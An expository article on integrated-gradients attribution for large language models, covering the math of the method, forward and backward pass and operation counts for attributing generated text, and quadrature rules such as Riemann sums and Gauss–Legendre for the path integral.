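# The Computational Cost of Integrated Gradients on Billion-Parameter Generative Models

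## Integrated gradients and text generation: the background

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a positive or negative score for how much it contributed to that output. To get the scores, IG averages the network's gradients along a straight line from a neutral input, called the baseline, to the real input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, all at Google, introduced the name in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) and gave the method its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). IG remains the most widely used of the methods that average gradients along a path, according to the taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

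The inventors of integrated gradients applied it mostly to networks that produce one answer per input, such as the label of a photograph. A language model produces a long series of outputs, one for each piece of text it writes, and each can have its own explanation. Current models also have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so every gradient takes a lot of computation.

### How a language model writes text

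Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "_sp" and "ending". (Captum is an open-source library of explanation methods from Meta.) Every token in the vocabulary has an ID number and a row in a large table. The row is a vector called the token's embedding, and in a billion-parameter model it typically holds a few thousand numbers. The model first looks up the embeddings of the input tokens, and everything it does after that is arithmetic on vectors.

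The model outputs the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Generation is autoregressive: the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 predictions, each of which depends on the prompt and all the earlier answer tokens.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of these 300 probabilities, an extremely small number. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and answer tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$,

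$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

If a two-token answer has token probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the whole answer has probability 0.1. The log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.61, which add up to −2.30.

IG explains one number at a time, called the target. For a language model, the target can be the log-probability of one output token or the sum of the log-probabilities of all output tokens, called the summed target. Captum uses the sum when a user supplies a text to explain. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing models by their attributions, does the same for multi-token answer options. A summed target gives each prompt token one score for the entire answer. Using a separate target for each output token gives an attribution matrix with one row of scores per output token, showing which words of the prompt mattered for each word of the answer.

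### Forward and backward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. The input embeddings pass through the layers (several dozen in a large model), and the model outputs next-token probabilities. A backward pass starts from one chosen number at the output, called the target, and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings. This procedure is called backpropagation, and it is also used to train neural networks. It produces the gradient, which gives, for each number in each input embedding, the rate at which the target changes when that number changes slightly.

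One backward pass computes all of these rates together, even for a prompt of 1,000 tokens with embeddings of 4,000 numbers, which has four million of them. Because backpropagation starts from a single number, each new output target needs a new backward pass. Each backward pass also uses intermediate values from a forward pass at the same input. The GPU has to keep these values in memory until the backward pass uses them.

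### The definition, worked by hand

Let $F$ be the function that turns the input into the target. The input is $x$, with coordinates $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the baseline is $x'$. The IG score of coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The variable $\alpha$ marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The fraction is the derivative of $F$ with respect to coordinate $i$ at that position, and the integral is its average over the line. The factor in front is the change in coordinate $i$ from the baseline to the real input.

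Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). The function rises from 0 to 12. At position $\alpha$ the point on the line is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so the two scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2 \int_0^1 2(2\alpha)(3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 \int_0^1 12\alpha^2\, d\alpha = 8,$$

$$\mathrm{IG}_2 = 3 \int_0^1 (2\alpha)^2\, d\alpha = 3 \int_0^1 4\alpha^2\, d\alpha = 4.$$

The first input gets two thirds of the rise and the second gets one third. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) derive the general rule that each input's share in a product of powers like this one is proportional to its exponent.

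Gradient × input is a substitute for IG that needs much less computation. It multiplies the gradient at the real input by the input's change from the baseline. Here it gives 24 and 12, a total three times too large. It can also give too little, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input gives the only input no credit. IG averages a slope of 1 on the first half of the line with a slope of 0 on the second half, multiplies by the distance of 2, and gets 1, the full rise. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues had found this flattening, which they call saturation, across an image classifier and a small language model. Saturation is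 the reason IG computes many gradients instead of one.

### Completeness

In the worked example the scores add up to 12, exactly the rise in the function. This property is completeness, and it holds for any sufficiently smooth $F$. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the target's value along the line. The chain rule gives the first line below, and the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the second:

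$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i},$$

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x').$$

When the target is a token's log-probability, the scores add up to the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probability at the real prompt and its probability at the baseline. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, the scores sum to log 500, or about 6.2. Users can compute this total with two forward passes and check their scores against it.

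IG can fail when the smoothness condition does not hold. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the partial derivatives do not exist anywhere, so IG is undefined. In mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, the target may jump where the choice of sub-networks changes, and gradients do not capture that jump.

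Methods other than IG also satisfy completeness. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG attributes the whole increase of 1 to the first input. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to real value, and it gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. They argued that IG is the only method of its type to satisfy a certain set of axioms, but later authors found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved that IG is unique under other sets of axioms.

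### Why IG works on embeddings and needs the weights

IG follows a straight line from baseline to input, which requires inputs that can change gradually. Token IDs can't, because the ID halfway between 500 and 900 is 700, which probably represents an unrelated word. Looking up a token in the embedding table also has no useful derivative, as Miglani and colleagues note, so gradient methods for language models start just after the lookup, at the embeddings. IG then produces a score for every number in every embedding, and adding up the scores within one embedding gives the token's score while preserving completeness.

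*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), for example, uses IG to find which tokens lead Microsoft's Phi-3 models to label a text as a test instead of real use. The models had to answer with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment", and the target was the difference between the raw scores for the two words. The paper averages gradients at 50 points on the line from all-zero embeddings to the text's own embeddings. Because the target was a single number, each text needed only one run of IG.

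The 2017 paper recommends all-zero embeddings as the baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that these correspond to no valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that an autoregressive model never learns to treat zeros as missing information. The model in that paper was trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask embedding could serve as a baseline already seen in training. Most text generators have no such embedding, so their IG scores depend partly on how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

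Backpropagation multiplies through the model's weights at every layer, so running IG requires access to them. Methods that only change the prompt and observe the output do not need the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and read answers, and white-box access as access to weights, internal values and gradients. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) points out that outsiders can use Claude and GPT only through a query interface. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model that provides its internal states. Anthropic and OpenAI can run IG on their own models, but outside researchers need open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

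In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) try to get around this by computing how removing parts of the prompt changes the probability that a smaller open model assigns to a closed model's answer. The scores therefore describe the smaller model, and how well they apply to the closed one is an open question.

The restriction limits outsiders less than it once did. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. Researchers may also lack enough hardware, but Michaelov and colleagues mention publicly funded services in the United States and Europe that give free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

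### Why the integral has no closed form

The integral for $x_1^2 x_2$ took one line of algebra because the function is a polynomial. Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers alternate between attention, which mixes information across tokens, and steps that process each token's vector separately. Attention uses softmax, which exponentiates its inputs and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Normalization steps divide each vector by a measure of its size, and the activation functions are usually not polynomials either. After dozens of layers, the derivative is still a well-defined function of $\alpha$, but nobody has a usable formula for its integral. Completeness makes the total attribution easy to compute, but dividing it among the tokens is harder.

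Integrated gradients can be computed exactly for simpler networks. If ReLU functions are a network's only nonlinearities, its gradient is constant on each of a finite number of stretches of the line. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) find these stretches, compute one gradient in each and add up the results. For three small image classifiers, the average number of gradients per image ranged from about 2,600 to 14,000. A transformer has no such stretches because softmax is curved everywhere.

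Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) redesign the network instead, in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They build networks for graph data entirely from polynomial operations, so that $2^{L-1}$ well-chosen points give the exact integral for a network of $L$ blocks. This bound is four points for three blocks, but more than two billion for 32 blocks, an ordinary depth for a language model. Existing transformers are also not polynomial.

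Software therefore approximates the integral with a weighted average of the gradients at $m$ points on the line, where $m$ is the step count. Each point requires a forward pass and a backward pass.

### From one word to a translated sentence

Sundararajan and colleagues first applied IG to a language model in 2016, to explain its prediction of a single word. Given the text "the shareholders claimed more", the small network assigned a probability of 0.5307 to "than" as the next word. IG assigned 0.6609 to "more", 0.1890 to "claimed" and negative scores to the other two words, for a total of 0.5322. The plain gradient for "more" was slightly negative, even though "than" often follows "more".

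In the 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues also applied IG to Google's translation system, which translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren". They attributed the probability of each output token separately to the input tokens. For the baseline, they set all input embeddings to zero except those of the start and end markers. The resulting matrix aligned the two sentences, with "und" attributed mostly to "and" and "Morgen" mostly to "morning".

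It was also the first sign of how much computation IG needs on generative models. The German sentence has five words and at least as many tokens. The network needed 100 to 1,000 steps per token, so explaining the sentence took at least 500 to 5,000 gradients, while producing it took roughly one run of the output half of the network per token. That network was small by current standards. It had eight layers for processing the input and eight for producing the output, according to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), and 278 million parameters, according to *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, has 70 billion parameters, about 250 times as many.

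The translation system also kept the English sentence separate from the German one, so the text to be scored had the same length for every output token. Most current language models are decoder-only, so the prompt and answer form a single sequence and each new token joins the input for the next. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that attribution on such models has to proceed step by step along with the generation. A 500-token answer has 500 separate targets, and the input for the last is 499 tokens longer than the input for the first.

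## Forward and backward passes per explained output token

With one forward and one backward pass at each point on the line, explaining one output token takes $m$ passes of each kind. Explaining all $T$ tokens of an answer one by one repeats this $T$ times:

$$\text{forward passes} = Tm, \qquad \text{backward passes} = Tm.$$

With 50 steps, explaining each token of a 500-token answer takes 25,000 forward and 25,000 backward passes. Checking completeness adds two forward passes per target, which hardly changes the total.

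Users do not always need this many passes. Some want to explain a single output token, such as the "yes" or "no" that opens an answer. Others want one set of scores for the whole answer, which the summed target provides. Only the full attribution matrix requires more than $m$ backward passes, and it can still be computed with $m$ forward passes.

| Request | Result | Forward passes | Backward passes |
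|---|---|---|---|
| One output token | One row of scores | $m$ | $m$ |
| Summed target | One row for the whole answer | $m$ | $m$ |
| Attribution matrix, token by token | $T$ rows | $Tm$ | $Tm$ |
| Attribution matrix, shared forward passes | $T$ rows | $m$ | $Tm$ |

### Explaining the whole answer as one number

The summed target needs no more passes than a single token because IG is linear in the target. Let $F_t$ be the log-probability of output token $t$, given the prompt and the earlier output tokens, and let $F = F_1 + \dots + F_T$. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the same is true of integrals, so

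$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{IG}_i(F_t).$$

The equality also holds for the approximation with $m$ points, as long as every output token uses the same points and weights. Software can therefore add the $T$ log-probabilities at the output and run one backward pass from the total. Apart from rounding errors, the resulting scores are the column sums of the attribution matrix. Captum instead computes its whole-answer scores by running IG once per output token and adding the rows.

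Summing a prompt token's scores over all output tokens hides how it affected each one, and the separate scores cannot be recovered from the sum. A prompt token that scores +2 for one output token and −2 for another gets a total of 0, the same as a prompt token that affected neither.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a summed target to explain the output of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The target is the log-probability of the complete response, including the reasoning, the answer and the end marker, or of just a part of it, such as the answer. Unlike IG, the method compares one run on the real prompt with one run on a masked prompt, then traces the difference back to the prompt tokens. This takes two forward passes and one modified backward pass, however long the response is.

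Pass counts for gradient methods are easy to misread when the target isn't stated. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) counts one forward and one backward pass for a gradient-based explanation of a model that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about an image. Those passes use a loss aggregated over all 2,000 tokens, so they produce a single set of scores. Separate scores for each token would take 2,000 backward passes, and IG would multiply either number by $m$.

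Methods whose scores are not linear in the target cannot use the shortcut. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, designed for decoder-only models. For each input token, HETA measures how strongly the target's log-probability curves when the token's embedding changes, and how much the predicted distribution shifts when the token is masked. It weights both by an estimate of how much information flows from the token to the target through attention.

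For a span of $K$ output tokens, HETA scores each token separately and then adds the scores. Because each score uses the absolute value of the curvature, curvatures of +3 and −3 for two output tokens contribute 6, whereas they would contribute 0 if HETA added the log-probabilities first. Pramanik and colleagues reuse the forward pass for the whole span, but the cost still grows roughly in proportion to $K$. In their own test set, they mostly explain only the first token of each answer.

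### When the separate rows matter

Adding up rows can be misleading when a model reaches its answer in several steps. If the model writes down an intermediate result and uses it to produce the final answer, much of the credit for that answer goes to the intermediate result, which is not part of the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that most existing methods discard this credit, and propose a method called CAGE that passes it back to the prompt.

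CAGE starts from a full table with one row for each generated token and one column for each earlier token, including those in the prompt. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales each row to sum to 1. Suppose the final answer's row assigns 0.6 to an intermediate result and 0.2 to each of two facts in the prompt, A and B. The intermediate result's own row assigns 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. CAGE then gives A a total of $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.74$ and B a total of $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. The direct scores alone would make the two facts look equally important.

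For the whole table, this calculation is a single matrix formula. If $A$ is the table of scaled scores, padded with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens, the total influence of every token on every later one is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The powers of $A$ correspond to chains of one, two, three or more steps. This takes very little work compared with filling in the table.

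Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It scored up to 134% better on their quality measures than adding up the rows did, and up to 40% better on average. However, CAGE loses completeness, because the results no longer add up to a change in log-probability once it has removed the negative scores and rescaled the rows.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does something similar for models that reason about images. It sums influence over every chain of generated tokens that links a piece of the input to the answer, so it also starts from a table of scores for pairs of tokens.

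Walker and Ewetz save computation by computing their tables for sentences instead of tokens. Because IG scores are linear in the target, the summed log-probability of a sentence can serve as one target and give one row. An answer of 100 tokens in five sentences then needs $5m$ backward passes instead of $100m$. The user still learns which parts of the prompt mattered for each sentence.

### One forward pass for all output tokens

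A model generates its answer one token at a time, but once the answer exists, a single forward pass over the prompt and answer together gives the probability of every answer token. Researchers call this teacher forcing. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents, uses teacher forcing to process a finished answer in parallel.

Teacher forcing gives the same probabilities as the original token-by-token run because the causal mask in decoder-only models restricts attention at each position to that position and the ones before it. The values computed at position 1,050 are therefore the same whether the text stops there or continues for another 50 tokens.

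The same reasoning applies to every point on the line from the baseline to the input. With a prompt of $P$ tokens, the model predicts output token $t$ at position $P + t - 1$, using the embeddings up to that position. The input for an earlier output token is therefore a prefix of the input for the last one. At each point, one forward pass over the longest input computes all $T$ targets, so $m$ forward passes are enough for the entire matrix.

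Output tokens can share forward passes only if they all use the same baseline, path and interpolation points. The earlier answer tokens can either stay fixed at their real embeddings or move from a baseline along with the prompt. Fixed tokens always get a score of zero because they do not change along the path. A method such as CAGE requires scores for the earlier answer tokens, so they have to move. Either choice allows shared forward passes if it is the same for every output token.

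Some variants of IG give each target its own path. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) builds the path for an image classifier from the classifier's own prediction. The path starts at the real image and changes the pixels so that the predicted probabilities become more equal across all classes. A version that needs less compute uses only the probability of the target class against that of all the others combined. A language model makes a different prediction at each position, so a method like this would follow a different path for each output token, and the tokens could not share forward passes.

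The backward passes can't be shared in the same way, because each one starts from a single target. Every row of the matrix therefore needs its own backward pass at each of the $m$ points. A GPU may run several in parallel, which saves time but does not reduce the arithmetic. It has to keep the intermediate values from the shared forward pass until all the backward passes have used them.

Forward-mode differentiation can take fewer passes than backpropagation when the prompt is much shorter than the answer. It carries derivatives from the input toward the output, so one pass computes how a change in one prompt token affects all $T$ targets. A prompt token's IG score depends only on the derivative in the direction of its change from the baseline, so each pass contributes to one column of the matrix. For a 20-token question with a 2,000-token answer, this would take 20 passes per point instead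 of 2,000. Backpropagation needs fewer passes for a long document with a short answer.

### Operations in a forward and a backward pass

Passes over long texts take more computation than passes over short ones, so a fair comparison has to count arithmetic operations rather than passes. Most of a language model's parameters are entries of matrices that multiply each token's vector. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for writing code, explains that each of these parameters is used in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters therefore takes about $2N$ operations per token.

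During training, a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. Computing the gradients with respect to each layer's inputs, which are passed back to the layer before it, takes about $2N$ operations per token in total. Computing the gradients with respect to the weights takes another $2N$. Adding the forward pass gives $6N$, the figure that *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses for a training step.

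IG leaves the weights frozen and only asks how the target changes with the embeddings. It needs the gradients with respect to the inputs but not those with respect to the weights:

| | Forward | Backward | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $2N$ | $4N$ | $6N$ |
| IG with frozen weights | $2N$ | $2N$ | $4N$ |

The saving depends on whether the software skips the weight gradients. If a program computes and discards them, IG takes $6N$ operations per token, 50% more than necessary.

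For mixture-of-experts models, $N$ counts only the active parameters: those that all tokens share and those of the few sub-networks, or experts, that process a given token. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) estimates costs for a model in which eight experts respond to any given query. The other experts do no computation in either the forward or the backward pass. A model with 400 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, takes about $8 \times 10^{10}$ operations per token for both passes, like an ordinary model with 20 billion parameters, but it still needs memory for all 400 billion. Different experts may be active at different points on the line, but their number usually stays the same.

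These counts leave out the operations attention uses to compare tokens, which grow with the length of the text. *CWM* counts $6SdL$ of these operations per token for a forward and a backward pass, where $S$ is the number of tokens in the text, $d$ the length of each token's vector and $L$ the number of layers. Freezing the weights does not reduce their number, because attention multiplies vectors that all depend on the input.

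A typical model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. For a text of 1,100 tokens, attention adds about $9 \times 10^8$ operations per token, less than 3% of the $3.2 \times 10^{10}$ from the parameters. Attention requires more operations than the parameters only when the text exceeds about 40,000 tokens.

### An example with 8 billion parameters

Take a model with 8 billion parameters, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens and a step count of 50. Leaving out attention's own work, the four tasks below take these numbers of operations:

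| Task | Operations | Compared with writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer, with a cache | $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 1 |
| IG with a summed target | $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ | 100 |
| Attribution matrix, shared forward passes | $8.5 \times 10^{16}$ | about 4,800 |
| Attribution matrix, token by token | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | about 9,500 |

When the model writes the answer, it stores the results that later tokens will need in a key-value cache, so each token goes through the model only once. The model processes the 1,000 prompt tokens and the first 99 answer tokens. It does not need to process the last answer token because no token follows it. At $2N = 1.6 \times 10^{10}$ operations each, the 1,099 tokens take $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ operations.

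The summed target takes exactly 100 times as many, because IG runs a forward and a backward pass over the same 1,099 tokens at each of 50 points. The ratio is $2m$ for any model, prompt and answer, as long as attention accounts for little of the computation. For extremely long texts it approaches $3m$, because attention takes about twice as much computation in the backward pass as in the forward pass. The cache from generating the answer does not help, since the prompt embeddings are different at almost every point on the line.

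Explaining the summed target also takes no more operations than explaining the last output token alone, because both need 50 forward and 50 backward passes over 1,099 tokens. A user who wants to explain the end of a long answer can explain the whole answer with the same amount of computation.

The token-by-token loop takes about 95 times as many operations as the summed target. The model processes 1,000 tokens to explain the first output token, 1,001 for the second and 1,099 for the last, for a total of 104,950 tokens at each point. This is a little less than 100 times 1,099 because the earlier inputs are shorter. Multiplying by 50 points and $4N$ operations per token gives

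$$104{,}950 \times 50 \times 3.2 \times 10^{10} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{17}.$$

Sharing forward passes saves almost half of this. In the loop, the forward passes take $8.4 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and so do the backward passes. Sharing reduces the forward part to $8.8 \times 10^{14}$ and leaves the backward part unchanged, so the new total is $8.5 \times 10^{16}$, of which the forward part is about 1%. This total assumes that each backward pass skips the positions after its target, where all the derivatives are zero. A program that includes them takes about $8.9 \times 10^{16}$ operations.

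A matrix with one row per sentence takes much less computation than one with a row per token. If the answer has five sentences of 20 tokens each, shared forward passes and five backward passes per point take about $5 \times 10^{15}$ operations, roughly 290 times as many as generating the answer. When sentence-level detail is enough, this avoids most of the extra computation that the full matrix requires compared with the summed target.

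Using a single gradient instead of an average would divide every IG figure in the example by 50. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrating along a path takes about 20 times as much computation as a one-gradient method, which is the ratio one would expect with about 20 steps.

The length of the answer affects the loop more than it affects the other methods. When the prompt is much longer than the answer, as in the example, the loop takes nearly $T$ times as many operations as the summed target. Doubling the answer to 200 tokens roughly doubles the work to $3.5 \times 10^{17}$. When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the inputs for the early output tokens are short, and the loop takes about $T/2$ times as many operations as the summed target. The work then grows with the square of the answer's length, so doubling the answer roughly quadruples the work.

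### Integrated gradients on long reasoning traces

Reasoning models often generate thousands of tokens before they give an answer. For a trace of 10,000 tokens and a short prompt, computing a full attribution matrix in a loop would take about 5,000 times as many operations as attributing a single target. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, avoid this by treating the trace as part of the input. Their target is the prediction of the correct final answer, and they use IG to score each trace token's contribution to it. They use 50 steps and typically start from the embedding of the padding token, which fills unused space in a batch of texts.

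For a 10,000-token trace and a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes

$$50 \times 10{,}000 \times 4 \times 7 \times 10^9 = 1.4 \times 10^{16}$$

operations, again leaving out attention's own work. The trace is 100 times as long as the answer in the previous example, yet it takes less work to explain than that answer's full matrix.

Models can learn to reason by imitating the traces of other models, but these traces contain many repetitions and abandoned attempts. Wang and colleagues wanted to train only on the parts that matter. They considered deleting one part at a time and measuring the effect on the answer, but rejected this because removing an early step often changes little if the later text that builds on it remains.

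They first split each trace into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They then computed two numbers for each segment from the IG scores of its $n$ tokens:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum |\mathrm{IG}|}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum \mathrm{IG}\right|}{\sum |\mathrm{IG}|}.$$

Strength measures how much a segment affected the answer in either direction. Consistency is 1 if all the scores in the segment have the same sign and close to 0 if positive and negative scores cancel. Wang and colleagues kept the strongest segments, which together made up 70% of the total strength, then dropped those with a consistency above 0.8. They regard highly consistent segments as shallow, for example because such segments only restate an answer the model has already found. In their analysis, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength.

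The experiment applied the method to traces for 817 mathematics questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model to compute the scores. Scoring one set of traces to choose the training data took about 7 GPU-hours, compared with about 8 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the complete traces.

The benefit was modest. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the chosen segments instead of the full traces raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 44.8% to 46.9% and shortened the average output from 16,520 to 13,506 tokens. These figures are for greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. With random sampling, which gives a steadier estimate because the model answers each question several times, accuracy rose from 50.9% to 51.7%. Training on randomly chosen segments gave 45.1% with greedy decoding and 50.8% with sampling. Choosing segments by IG score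 thus worked better than choosing them at random, but most of the accuracy gain appeared only under greedy decoding.

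## Riemann sums and Gauss–Legendre quadrature

The computation for integrated gradients is proportional to the step count $m$, so a quadrature rule that reaches the same accuracy with half as many points halves the work, both for a single row of scores and for a full attribution matrix. Changing the rule adds almost no computation, because weighting and summing the gradients takes very little time compared with the passes that produce them.

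A quadrature rule consists of $m$ positions $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ on the line and a weight for each. It replaces the integral with a sum:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha_k (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The weights should add up to 1, so that the rule is exact when the gradient is constant along the line. All input coordinates share the same points, so one set may have to work for millions of different integrals. We write $h(\alpha)$ for the gradient with respect to one coordinate at position $\alpha$.

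### Evenly spaced points

Riemann sums divide the line into $m$ equal intervals and evaluate $h$ once in each. The left rule evaluates it at the start of each interval, the right rule at the end, and the midpoint rule in the middle. The trapezoidal rule connects neighboring values of $h$ with straight segments and adds up the areas under them. Its $m$ points include both ends of the line, so they form $m - 1$ intervals.

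The last column of this table applies each rule to $h(\alpha) = 5\alpha^4$ with three points. The exact integral is 1.

| Rule | Points | Weights | Error for smooth $h$ | Result for $5\alpha^4$, $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $0, \frac{1}{m}, \dots, \frac{m-1}{m}$ | $\frac{1}{m}$ each | order $1/m$ | 0.35 |
| Right | $\frac{1}{m}, \frac{2}{m}, \dots, 1$ | $\frac{1}{m}$ each | order $1/m$ | 2.02 |
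| Midpoint | $\frac{1}{2m}, \frac{3}{2m}, \dots, \frac{2m-1}{2m}$ | $\frac{1}{m}$ each | order $1/m^2$ | 0.91 |
| Trapezoidal | $0, \frac{1}{m-1}, \dots, 1$ | $\frac{1}{m-1}$, half that at the ends | order $1/m^2$ | 1.41 |

The right rule evaluates the function at 1/3, 2/3 and 1, where its values are 0.06, 0.99 and 5. Their average is 2.02, about twice the correct result, because the function rises steeply near the end and the rule uses the endpoint value for the whole last third of the line. The left rule leaves out the endpoint and averages 0, 0.06 and 0.99.

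These errors follow a pattern. On an interval of width $1/m$ where $h$ rises with slope $s$, the left rule misses a triangle with an area of $s/(2m^2)$. Adding up the triangles gives a total error of about

$$\frac{h(1) - h(0)}{2m}.$$

The right rule overshoots by about the same amount. With the midpoint rule, the overshoot on one half of each interval cancels the undershoot on the other half, as long as $h$ is close to a straight line there. The remaining error comes from curvature and is about $\big(h'(1) - h'(0)\big)/(24m^2)$. The trapezoidal rule is the average of the left and right rules on the same intervals, so their errors of order $1/m$ also cancel.

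The integral of $5\alpha^4$ from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. With 50 points, the right rule gives 1.051 and the midpoint rule gives 0.9997. Both require 50 gradients, but the right rule would need about 7,500 to match the midpoint rule's accuracy.

Gradient × input is the right Riemann sum with a single point, so *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which compares ways to attribute language model outputs, describes it as single-step IG. For the integrand $5\alpha^4$, it would give 5, while the exact integral from 0 to 1 is 1.

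Random points are less efficient than evenly spaced ones. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical error of random sampling as order $1/\sqrt{m}$, compared with $1/m$ for a Riemann sum on a continuously differentiable function. Reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many points with random sampling, 10 times as many with the left rule, or about three times as many with the midpoint rule.

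A small mistake in the weights can cancel the benefit of a better rule. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, a module copied from Captum, places the $n$ points of the trapezoidal rule correctly from 0 to 1, but it gives the inner points a weight of $1/n$ instead of $1/(n-1)$ and the end points a weight of $1/(2n)$. The weights add up to $(n-1)/n$ instead of 1, so with 50 points every score is 2% smaller than the trapezoidal rule would make it, even if the gradient is constant.

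Better rules help on a very smooth model, as the theory predicts. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) computes IG for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts with smooth curves, trained on wine data. The trapezoidal rule was clearly more accurate than the right rule. The paper reports the same for Simpson's rule, which fits a parabola through every three points, but its printed formula weights the three points by 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 instead of Simpson's 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The printed weights are those of the trapezoidal rule on intervals half as wide.

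### Gauss–Legendre quadrature

Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses both the points and the weights to fit polynomials. The points are the roots of a Legendre polynomial, one of a series of polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1. For three points the polynomial is $P_3(t) = (5t^3 - 3t)/2$, with roots at 0 and $\pm\sqrt{0.6}$. The formula $\alpha = (t + 1)/2$ moves them to the interval from 0 to 1, and halving the weights accounts for the shorter interval. This gives

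$$\alpha = 0.1127,\ 0.5,\ 0.8873, \qquad w = \tfrac{5}{18},\ \tfrac{8}{18},\ \tfrac{5}{18}.$$

For $5\alpha^4$ the weighted sum is

$$5 \left( \tfrac{5}{18} \times 0.00016 + \tfrac{8}{18} \times 0.0625 + \tfrac{5}{18} \times 0.61984 \right) = 1.$$

The result is exact, apart from the rounding of the printed digits, because $n$ Gauss–Legendre points integrate every polynomial of degree up to $2n - 1$ exactly. Three points are therefore exact up to degree 5, and $5\alpha^4$ has degree 4.

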